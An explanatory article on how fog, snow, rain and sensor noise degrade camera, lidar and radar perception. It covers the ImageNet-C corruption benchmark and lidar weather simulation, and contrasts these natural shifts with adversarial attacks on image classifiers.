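# Sensor noise, snow and weather as natural distribution shifts, and how they differ from adversarial attack

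## What weather and sensor noise do to a model's input

Machine-learning systems that interpret images make more mistakes when the images look unlike those in their training data. On a clear road, the neural network in a car that steers by cameras finds the vehicle ahead from edges, colour and contrast. In fog, that vehicle turns pale grey, its outline fades into the background, and the network may miss it. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, lists four crashes in which the car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

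Now suppose the air is clear, but someone alters the image. An attacker who knows the network can compute which pixels to change, and by how much, so that the network fails to detect the vehicle. A person comparing the two images may notice no difference. The car makes the same error as in fog, but fog does not depend on which network the car runs, whereas the attacker computed the change from that network's responses.

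### Shifts, corruptions and attacks

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training data has a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x, such as images, and labels y, such as "car". Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Fog comes close to fitting this definition, since a foggy picture of a car is still a picture of a car. A shift is *natural* when the environment or the sensor produces it and nobody is trying to cause errors.

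A *corruption* is a change that degrades an input but leaves its correct label the same, such as noise, blur, snow or fog. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C test set, distinguishes the two by whether someone has tailored the change to the classifier. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on corruptions, adds that corruptions are visible and adversarial noise is not. Visibility is the weaker criterion, because some attackers put a conspicuous printed patch into the scene, and faint sensor noise can escape the eye. An attack is always model-dependent, meaning that the attacker chooses it based on how a particular model behaves.

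A *threat model* states security researchers' assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or merely a less confident right one. The attacker can inspect the model's internals in a "white-box" attack, but has to work from the model's answers or a substitute model in a "black-box" attack. The attacker is often limited to small changes, for instance by a maximum alteration per pixel. Weather has no goal or knowledge, so the nearest equivalent to a threat model is a description of conditions, such as how thick the fog gets at a given place and how often.

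### Noise, blur and glare in the camera

A digital camera converts photons to electrons, electrons to a voltage, and the voltage to a number for each pixel. Errors enter at every step. The earliest is *shot noise*, which occurs because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 20% for 25. Even a perfect sensor would have shot noise, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out.

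The electronics then add *read noise* while they measure the charge. Its size does not depend on how bright the scene is, so it matters much more at night than at noon. Engineers usually approximate it with a Gaussian distribution, although measurements in the same 2020 paper show more extreme values than a Gaussian would give. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, model the recorded image as the clean signal plus four terms: shot noise, read noise, banding (stripes caused by an error shared by all pixels in a row) and the rounding error from converting a continuous voltage to whole numbers.

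Low-light images can also contain an error from the sensor's black level, the reading it gives when no light falls on it. The camera first subtracts a recorded black level from the image, but this value can be slightly wrong because the true level drifts with temperature and exposure time. Low-light processing then brightens the image, often by a factor of 100 to 200, which also amplifies the error. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the purplish cast of many night photographs to this error. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces independent noise but doesn't remove this offset, because all the pixels share it.

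Bit errors in storage or transmission scatter wrong-coloured dots over the picture. A lens focused at the wrong distance blurs objects at other distances, and a camera that moves during the exposure smears the image along its path. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) reports that glare from very strong light can reduce a camera's visibility almost to zero, and that reflections off glossy surfaces make it hard to choose an exposure. A camera behind a windscreen may also pick up a reflection of the car's interior, and a single camera can't measure depth to distinguish that reflection from the road.

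A single drop of water on the lens can make a camera useless, however high its resolution. Snowflakes that land on the lens melt into slush, which can refreeze into an opaque block.

### Why camera, lidar and radar fail differently

Many vehicles carry two other kinds of sensor. *Lidar* sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Radar* does much the same with radio waves. How well each of the three sensors copes with weather depends largely on the size of the particles in the air relative to the wavelength it detects. Waves scatter strongly off particles of about their own wavelength or larger, but pass much smaller ones almost undisturbed.

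Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, and automotive lidar works at 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres, so fog scatters both. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, a hundred times the size of the largest droplet, so fog scatters it very little. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, therefore adds fog to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data.

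For the camera they use a standard formula from atmospheric optics, Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the light that a pixel would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object and β measures how dense the fog is. A fraction t of the object's light gets through, and the fog adds a fraction 1 − t of its own brightness. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, which is about 3/β. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a car 25 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast, while one at 100 metres keeps about 0.25%. Fog therefore hides distant objects before near ones. At night it also scatters the light of lamps, which puts halos around them and can spread a bright haze over the whole image.

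Lidar light crosses the fog twice, out and back, so fog multiplies its strength by e^(−2αR) at range R, where α corresponds to β. For the same car at 25 metres in the same fog, the echo drops to about 5% of its clear-air strength. Droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes, and where these are stronger than the car's echo, the lidar records a point in mid-air instead of one on the car. Zhang and colleagues describe a chamber test with 17-metre visibility in which the lidar registered a human figure only from 13 metres away, with very few points on it.

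Ordinary rain has little effect on a lidar's laser beam, but drops on the sensor's window can remove a quarter to a half of the signal. Snowflakes create false echoes, block the view of objects and weaken the echoes that do return. Snow whirled up by the car ahead can also leave holes in the point cloud in front of the vehicle and behind it.

Rain is the worst weather for radar because raindrops can be about as large as a millimetre-wave radar's wavelength. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, cite military measurements from 1988 that ranked rain above the other conditions for this reason. The effect is still moderate. Zhang and colleagues give a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar in heavy rain, against about 35 for lidar in comparable visibility. Over the round trip to a target 100 metres away, radar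 therefore keeps about 63% of its signal and lidar about 20%. Rain also returns echoes, which can hide a weak reflector such as a pedestrian.

Radar lacks detail. Longer waves require a larger antenna to separate two directions, so a car radar may merge two objects that are close together. In weather that blocks a camera's view, radar can often detect an object but not identify it.

### Distorted, lost and changed

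The effect of weather on a model depends on whether the input still contains the information needed for a correct answer. Weather can distort that information without removing it, remove it, or change the scene while the sensor works normally.

Light fog distorts an image in a way that can be partly reversed. If the distance, the fog density and the fog's brightness are known, Koschmieder's law can be solved for the clear image: J = (I − A·(1 − t)) / t, where I is the foggy image, A is the fog's brightness and t is the fraction of light that passes through the fog. A network trained on foggy images may achieve something similar without the formula, so a better model can help up to a point. But dividing by t also multiplies the sensor noise by 1/t, which is a factor of 20 at the limit of visibility, where t is 0.05. In an ordinary 8-bit image, an object whose tones once spanned all 256 brightness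 levels then spans only about 13. As fog thickens, distortion gradually becomes loss of information.

Information can also disappear inside the sensor. A typical lidar records the returning light as a continuous waveform, keeps the two or three strongest peaks for each ray and discards the rest. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often the true echo is among those peaks in fog. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres from a purpose-built lidar, released machine-made fog in between and stored the whole waveform. In their hardest recordings, where the echoes from the cars had fallen below 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest peaks on only 34.9% of the rays that should have hit an object. On the other rays, an ordinary point cloud would not contain the object's surface, and software using it could at best infer the surface from neighbouring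 points. The full waveform provides more information, but on some rays it had no peak at all where the object stood, and the researchers had to mark the object's position from a recording made before the fog.

Ice or mud on a lens causes information loss by blocking light from the sensor. No model can recover the blocked details from that image. It can guess them from earlier frames, a stored map or what it has learned about how roads usually look, and the guess may be right, but it isn't based on the blocked part of the image. The remedies are physical: a wiper, a heater, a second sensor, or a driver who is warned in time.

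Snow can hide lane markings even when the camera is clean and the image is sharp. The image correctly shows a white road, so removing noise would not help. A model trained on winter roads can do better because it can use kerbs, wheel tracks and the line of parked cars, but it cannot recover the position of the hidden paint. The correct answer may also change if traffic follows the ruts instead of the lanes. The relationship between inputs and labels has then changed, so the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift.

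In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) studied lidar recordings from two winter driving datasets and found that cars in the snowiest frames tended to have more laser points, which made them easier to detect. The pattern persisted after they filtered out the falling flakes. They suggest that settled snow enlarges a car's surface and covers shiny paint, which reflects the laser away, with a matt layer that scatters some of it back. They have not yet tested the physics behind this hypothesis. Still, their data are evidence against treating snow as a single quantity that always makes detection harder.

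Researchers disagree about how much the difference between weather and attack matters. Some think the two differ in kind and need separate tests and remedies. Others think both expose the same weakness in how networks classify images. A third group accepts that nature has no intentions but would still test models as an attacker would, by searching for the fog or snow that harms a given model most. Much of the dispute is over empirical questions: whether training against attacks also helps in bad weather, whether errors in artificial snow and fog predict errors in real snow and fog, and which defences work only because the weather does not react to them.

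## How benchmark corruptions imitate noise, snow and fog

Most tests of how models perform in bad weather use artificial weather. Photographs of real fog and snow are scarce, and somebody has to label each one by hand. An algorithm can add snow to photographs that already have labels, and researchers can then compare results on the snowy and original versions to count the errors the snow caused. How well such a test measures the effect of real snow depends on how closely the algorithm imitates it.

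### The 75 corruptions of ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "toucan" and "pelican". Its validation set is a part that researchers keep back for testing. To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
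- Weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Many corruptions also vary at random within a level, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image.

The paper describes each corruption in one sentence, and its released code contains the details. The settings below come from a copy of that code in YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library, which adapted it to more image sizes and uses a different motion-blur routine. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

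For Gaussian noise, the code adds a random number to every pixel in each of the three colour channels and limits the results to between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.08 at the lowest severity and 0.38 at the highest, more than a third of the range from black to white. Each pixel's error is independent of its neighbours'. This imitates read noise fairly well, but it leaves out banding and the colour cast from a wrong black level.

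For shot noise, the code treats a white pixel as collecting c photons on average and a half-bright pixel as collecting c/2. It draws a photon count from a Poisson distribution, which describes random arrivals, and divides the count by c. At the lowest severity c is 60, so a white pixel varies by about 13%. At the highest c is 3, so each colour value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The noise depends on brightness, as real shot noise does. But the code starts from a finished photograph, and the camera has already adjusted its tones for display, so the pixel values are no longer proportional to photon counts.

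Snow takes more steps:

1. Draw a random brightness for every pixel of an empty layer.
2. Enlarge the layer by a factor of 2 to 4.5, which turns single pixels into blobs.
3. Set all values below a threshold to zero, which leaves separate flakes.
4. Smear the flakes in a random direction within 45 degrees of the vertical, as though they were falling during the exposure.
5. Blend the photograph with a whitened grey copy of itself.
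6. Add the flakes to the photograph, then add them again, rotated by 180 degrees.

The whitening in step 5 causes much of the damage. At the highest severity, it turns every grey pixel brighter than about 0.63 pure white, even where no flake falls, while darker tones keep their contrast. The simulation also doesn't model the flakes' distance from the camera. In real snowfall, flakes near the lens look large and blurred, and distant ones merge into a veil that hides far objects more than near ones. ImageNet-C doesn't add settled snow either, so meadows stay green and roads keep their lane markings even in heavy snowfall.

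To imitate frost, the code cuts a random piece from one of five photographs of ice crystals and adds it to the image. At the highest severity, it adds 60% of each original pixel value to 75% of the matching frost value. Part of the original therefore shows through almost everywhere, whereas an opaque block of ice on a lens would hide the view entirely. The exceptions are pixels where the sum exceeds 1 and the code clips it to 1.

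For fog, the code generates a random cloud pattern with the *diamond-square algorithm*. The algorithm starts from a coarse grid of values. It sets the centre of each square to the mean of the four corners plus a random amount, then fills in the midpoints of the sides in the same way from their four nearest neighbours. It then halves the grid spacing, shrinks the random amount and repeats until every pixel has a value. The early rounds produce large patches of fog, and the later rounds add finer detail.

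The code then mixes this pattern p into the image x with a strength c. For an image that contains some pure white, the result is

(x + c·p) / (1 + c)

which equals x·t + p·(1 − t) if t = 1/(1 + c). This has the form of Koschmieder's law, but with t the same at every pixel and the fog's brightness p varying at random. In real daytime fog, t falls with distance and the fog's brightness is roughly constant. The strength c runs from 1.5 to 3, so every object keeps 40% of its contrast in the lightest fog and 25% in the densest, however far away it is.

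Brightness, the last corruption in the weather group, only makes the whole image lighter. None of the 15 corruptions uses scene depth, which ImageNet does not record.

### What a score of 78 means

Some corruptions cause more errors than others in every network. To make the results comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

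CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where the sums run over the five severities. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Both are percentages, with AlexNet at 100, and lower is better.

A model can achieve a low mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. A second measure therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

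Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

ResNet-50, a later network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE is 76.7. The table gives its results for the noise and weather groups and for JPEG compression. ResNet-50's error rates in the table are calculated by multiplying its CE by AlexNet's error rate.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error rate | ResNet-50's relative CE |
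|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% | 107 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 132 |

ResNet-50's scores average 69 on the weather corruptions and about 82 on the noise corruptions, so it improves on AlexNet more in artificial weather than in noise. Some of that difference comes from brightness, which is grouped with weather but is not really bad weather.

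A score of 78 for snow means that ResNet-50 makes 78% as many errors as AlexNet on the same snowy images. ResNet-50's actual error rate on them is about 68%. Scores for different corruptions can't be compared to find which is harder for ResNet-50. Snow and JPEG compression have almost the same score, yet the network makes far more errors on snow. The score also can't be converted into an error rate for a given winter's day, because the five severities don't correspond to particular snowfall rates or visibilities. It might still rank models correctly for real weather, but that would have to be tested separately.

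On relative CE, ResNet-50 does no better in snow than AlexNet. Snow adds about 44 percentage points to its error rate and 43 to AlexNet's. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two networks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages accurate models, because their error rates have more room to rise. AlexNet already fails on 43.5% of clean images, so its error rate can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76. More accurate networks can still improve on this measure, as ResNeXt-101 does. It is a larger network with a clean error of 21.0% and a relative mCE of 80.1.

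The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, however often each occurs. Snow, frost and fog together make up a fifth of it, so a large improvement on other corruptions can be mistaken for better performance on weather. Hendrycks (2021) lists scores for a ResNet-50 that first trained on a much larger set of ImageNet photographs. Its mCE is 65.8, which is 11 points better than that of a ResNet-50 without this extra training. The noise scores improved by about 19 points on average and the weather scores by 5 or 6.

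Testing many kinds of corruption helps catch remedies that solve one problem and create another. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from the images before ResNet-50 classified them, and the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter also erased fine detail from images with other corruptions.

### The rule against training on the test

A network that trains on ImageNet-C's snow may learn to recognise that pattern of streaks, and its score is then a poor guide to how it handles other snow. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers to state clearly if they have done so. They allow training with other distortions and with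 routine changes such as cropping and mirroring. They want to measure how a model handles corruptions it has never seen, since people cope easily with an unfamiliar photo filter.

The boundary between permitted training data and the test corruptions is not sharp. For example, the rules allow training with uniform noise, which looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a method that trains on uniform noise, the mCE got worse at every setting they tried.

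The benchmark also includes four extra corruptions for tuning a model before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. According to the documentation for *imagecorruptions imaug*, a PyPI package that generates the same corruptions, anyone who has trained on the main 15 should test on these four instead.

### ImageNet-P and flickering answers

A car's camera delivers a stream of images, and a model whose answer changes from frame to frame is hard to use even if it is often right. ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published together with ImageNet-C, measures this instability. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of small change that include snow, brightness, rotation and two kinds of noise. In most sequences each frame slightly alters the one before. The *flip probability* is the share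 of neighbouring frames on which the model gives different answers:

FP = (number of neighbouring pairs with different answers) / (m·(n − 1))

for m sequences of n frames each. Noise does not build up over time, so in noise sequences the comparison is between each noisy frame and the clean first one. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the *flip rate*.

For snow, AlexNet's flip probability is 11.93%. ResNet-50's flip rate is 63, meaning 63% of AlexNet's flip probability, so its prediction changes between about 7.5% of neighbouring frame pairs. Over 30 transitions, that is two or three changes, even though the object stays the same. The measure ignores whether predictions are correct, so a model that gave every frame the same label would score zero, the best possible result.

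### Fog that thickens with distance

Koschmieder's law, I = J·t + A·(1 − t) with t = e^(−βd), requires the distance d at every pixel. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied it to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken with pairs of cameras whose slightly different views reveal distance. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five fog densities, from β = 0.005 per metre (visibility of about 600 metres) to β = 0.06 (about 50 metres).

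Two equally dark cars, each with a pixel value of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, are in fog with a brightness of 200 and β = 0.02, which gives a visibility of about 150 metres. For the car 20 metres away, t = e^(−0.4) = 0.67, and the pixel becomes 50 × 0.67 + 200 × 0.33, or about 99. For the car 100 metres away, t = e^(−2) = 0.135, and the pixel becomes about 180. The near car therefore differs from the fog by about 100 levels and the far car by about 20. ImageNet-C's fog would fade both cars equally, except for differences caused by its random cloud pattern.

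The formula needs good distances, but the estimates that come with Cityscapes contain large errors and holes. Sakaridis and colleagues first discard distances for which the two cameras' colours do not match. They then divide the picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour, fit a plane to each patch with enough reliable distances, and give each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Finally, they smooth t while preserving the visible edges of objects.

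To test whether the full procedure helps, they trained the same network on fog made with it and on fog from a cruder procedure that fills each hole with the nearest known distance. The network then labeled every pixel in 101 photographs of real fog. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 37.8% after training with the full procedure, 36.2% with the cruder one and 34.9% without any fog training. The test set is small, but the result suggests that accurate depth makes artificial fog more useful.

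Errors remained at the edges of objects, where distance changes abruptly. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* (2019) reduces them using labelled object outlines. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids them by adding fog to computer-generated streets, for which the exact distance of every pixel is available, but the streets themselves are artificial.

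Even with perfect distances, the formula assumes that the fog has the same density and brightness throughout the scene, which generally holds only by day. It also leaves sunlight and sharp shadows in place. Sakaridis and colleagues found that fog looked wrong on sunny scenes, which make up most of Cityscapes. For their high-quality set, they kept only the 550 of 3,475 images that had an overcast sky and a usable estimate of the fog's brightness.

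### Fog and snow for lidar

A lidar point cloud already contains distances, so a simulator can calculate what fog would do to each laser pulse. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, start from a recording made in clear weather and treat every point separately. For a point at range R they:

1. multiply its strength by e^(−2αR), where α is the density of the fog, to find how much of the true echo survives;
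2. calculate the echo that the fog itself would return at each distance along the beam, and find its peak;
3. compare the two. If the true echo is stronger, the point stays in place and becomes fainter. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves to the distance of that peak.

The last step also adds some random variation, since otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the sensor.

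The simulation reproduces a pattern that Hahner and colleagues found in real recordings. On one foggy road, many false points appeared on the side with open space behind the guardrail and hardly any on the side with a hill, because the hill returned a strong echo of its own. Manufacturers do not publish all the details of their sensors, however, so the researchers had to estimate some settings. For example, they chose the reflectivity of objects to match the echo strengths in real fog.

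Researchers trained five detection programs on clear-weather recordings with simulated fog added, then tested them in dense real fog. For cars at the middle of three difficulty levels, average precision (a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects without false alarms) was 1 to 5 points higher than after training on clear weather alone. PV-RCNN, the best of the five when trained without simulated fog, improved from 46.0 to 47.4. It scores about 77 on clear-weather scenes, so most of the gap remained, perhaps partly because the point clouds recorded in fog contained no echoes at all from some cars.

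Snow needs a different method because a single flake is large enough to block part of a beam. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, scatter virtual flakes around the sensor as opaque spheres. The number and sizes of the flakes depend on the snowfall rate, which can be up to 2.5 millimetres per hour. For each beam, they calculate which flakes it hits and what fraction of the beam each one covers. An echo's strength is proportional to that fraction and falls with the square of the distance. They add up the echoes from the flakes and the object and keep the highest peak as the lidar's reading.

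Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so a flake at 5 metres returns 100 times as much light as an equally reflective car at 50 metres for the same share of the beam. A flake that covers just over 1% of the beam can therefore produce the stronger echo, which moves the car's point to 5 metres. Beams that hit no flake keep their original reading, whereas an earlier simulator, LISA, weakened every point according to its distance.

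The same program also simulates wet roads. A thin film of water reflects laser light away from the sensor like a mirror, and Hahner and colleagues say this is the main reason road surfaces lose points in their real recordings. Models trained on their simulation do better in real snowfall than models trained on clear weather or on competing simulations. The simulation leaves out snow that has settled on cars.

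### Adding depth to ordinary photographs

ImageNet doesn't record how far objects are from the camera, but a neural network can estimate those distances from a single picture. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses such estimates to apply depth-aware corruptions to ImageNet and other ordinary photo collections. Most of its 20 corruptions depend on the scene's geometry. Fog follows Koschmieder's law, camera movement blurs near objects more than distant ones, and a lens can focus on the foreground while the background blurs. The noise is also more realistic than ImageNet-C's because it combines shot noise with electronic noise, and the low-light version darkens the picture before adding them.

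To allow a fair comparison with ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues matched the severities of the corruptions that appear in both suites. At each severity, the two versions differ from the clean originals by the same average amount, according to a standard measure of image similarity. A difference in a model's results therefore reflects where in the picture the damage falls more than how much of it there is. The suite is a narrow test of weather. Fog is its only weather corruption, and its first released dataset applies it mostly to indoor scenes, such as living rooms and kitchens.

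Other suites apply the ImageNet-C approach to driving data. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C corrupt the camera images and lidar point clouds of KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used driving datasets. Robo3D covers only lidar and includes fog, snow, wet ground and faults such as missing laser beams. Tests for vehicles that combine several sensors are harder to design, because dense fog in the camera image and light fog in the point cloud would never occur together in nature. Some benchmarks from 2026 focus on sensor faults, and VLM-RobustBench extends corruption tests to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

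## The case that weather and attack differ in kind

Adversarial attacks depend on the model, unlike weather. On one view, this difference is important enough that the two need separate definitions of robustness, separate tests and separate defences.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich give a formula for each. Let f be a classifier and (x, y) a random image with its correct label. Let C be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. *Corruption robustness* is then

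E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

To estimate it, a tester picks a corruption at random according to those frequencies, applies it to a random image and records whether the classifier is right. Over many repetitions, the share of right answers gives the average-case robustness. For attacks, the formula is

min_{‖δ‖ < b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size (for instance, the largest change to any one pixel) and b is a small limit on that size. The result is the classifier's worst-case robustness, meaning its accuracy under the most damaging change within the limit.

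The frequencies in the corruption formula describe the weather, so they stay the same whichever classifier someone tests. The minimum in the attack formula depends on the classifier f, so if the defender replaces f, a different δ will usually do the most damage.

A classifier's average accuracy in bad weather can be far higher than its lowest accuracy in any one condition. Suppose it is right on 99% of images in snow, 95% in fog and 20% under a rare pattern of ice on the lens. If these conditions make up 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of bad weather, its average accuracy is 97.7% and its lowest is 20%. If accuracy under ice then falls to zero, the average drops by only 0.02 points. But a tester can also take a minimum over kinds of weather, and some researchers search for the snow and fog that harm a model most. The case for a difference in kind therefore has to depend on who or what selects the input.

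As printed, the attack formula applies a single change δ to every image. Most attacks compute a separate change for each image, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define them that way in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Suppose that, of two images, change A makes the classifier fail only on the first and change B only on the second. Applying either change to both images leaves accuracy at 50%, while choosing a change for each image reduces it to zero.

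### Who goes first

Gilmer and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game in which the defender builds a model and the attacker supplies its inputs. Who moves first matters a great deal. If the attacker must choose a procedure for supplying inputs before the defender builds the model, the procedure can't depend on the model, so it defines a fixed probability distribution over inputs. The defender can then train a new model on samples from that distribution, and the procedure will keep producing the same kinds of input.

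If the defender moves first, the attacker can use the finished model to compute attacks, so each model has its own distribution of attacks. Training on the attacks against one model produces a new model, and the attacker then computes new attacks against that one, so the defender has no fixed distribution to sample from.

Weather does not change in response to the model. A company can record snow for a winter, train on the recordings and release an improved model, and the next winter's snow will be no more likely to contain the patterns that the improved model gets wrong. The company can even let the model adjust itself during a drive, a method known as test-time adaptation, because nobody chooses the fog to mislead the adjustment.

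Gilmer and colleagues mention evidence about both fixed distortions and attackers who adapt. Networks trained on the distorted text of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, learned to read it better than people do. The distortions were random but came from a fixed procedure. Defences that try to detect adversarial examples by their unusual statistics can work against an attacker who has already committed to a method, but the security researchers Carlini and Wagner defeated many of them with attacks that took the detector into account.

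The amount of computation needed for training also differs. A developer can generate a set of snowy images once and reuse it throughout training. In *adversarial training*, the standard defence, the developer attacks the current model, trains it on the results, and has to generate new attacks as the model changes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an attack of k steps multiplies training time by about k.

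The distinction is older than machine learning. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* reproduces a passage from 1950 in which Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, asks whether the scientist's opponent is a force that works against order, which he calls a Manichaean devil, or merely the absence of order, which he calls an Augustinian devil. Snow and sensor noise are examples of the Augustinian kind.

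A fixed distribution can still be hard to learn. A condition that appears in one image in 100,000 provides only ten examples in a million images, and training cannot restore information that thick fog has removed from an image. The who-goes-first argument shows that progress against weather lasts, but not how fast it will be.

### One failure in a thousand

The contrast persists even when the attacker uses nothing but ordinary snow. Suppose that a model errs on 1 in 1,000 snow patterns and that the patterns are independent of one another. Random snow then causes errors on 0.1% of images. An attacker who can try 5,000 patterns and see the model's answers will find at least one failure with probability

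1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. Half of all such attackers would succeed within 693 tries. None of them needs to know anything about the inside of the model. They draw the same patterns that nature does, but they keep the one that fails and discard the rest.

In the simplest version of this, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits an unaltered image and hopes the model gets it wrong, or keeps submitting images until it does. They also tried a slightly more active version on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its defence had withstood every attempt to break it with small pixel changes, the kind of attack it was designed to resist. The researchers drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and half the time they caused an error within six tries.

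Suppose a tester runs a model on 3,000 representative snow patterns and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.001)^3000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that random snow causes errors on at most about 0.1% of images.

This is weak evidence about attackers, because their success also depends on how many tries they get. If the failure rate is 0.1% or less, an attacker limited to ten random patterns succeeds at most about 1% of the time, but with 5,000 tries the success rate could be as high as 99%. If the attacker can compute patterns that never occur in real snow, the test sets no limit on the success rate, however many snowy images it includes.

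In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and colleagues showed that an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than 1 in 100 million random inputs. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need to try about 300 million random inputs without a failure. The mathematical result behind this finding applies only to the artificial data, so it is uncertain whether ordinary photographs behave the same way.

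Another problem with testing against attackers is that the tester has to conduct the attack, and a weak attack makes the model look stronger than it is. Kannan and colleagues proposed a defence called adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and an attacked copy of it. They reported that an ImageNet classifier with this defence correctly classified 27.9% of attacked images, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training. Their attacks took up to 10 steps and could change each colour value by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

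*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) kept the limit of 16 but let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and in 98.6% of cases the model gave the exact wrong answer the attack targeted. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the model they had released, but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

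Testing a model on a sample of snowy images can overestimate or underestimate its robustness, and a larger sample reduces the error at a known rate. A failed attack can only make the model look more robust than it is, and nobody knows in advance how many more failures a better search would find. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

### Repeated failures and secret models

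The model in the example makes about five mistakes over 5,000 random snow patterns, an error rate of 0.1%, and nobody can predict when they will happen. An attacker who has found one failing pattern and can reproduce it accurately can use it on every occasion that matters, which raises the error rate on those occasions to nearly 100%.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, makes this point in a passage where he disagrees with his co-authors. They argue that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replies that for security the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes a single altered version of each image. These versions are such a tiny share of all possible images that random sampling would practically never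 produce one, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

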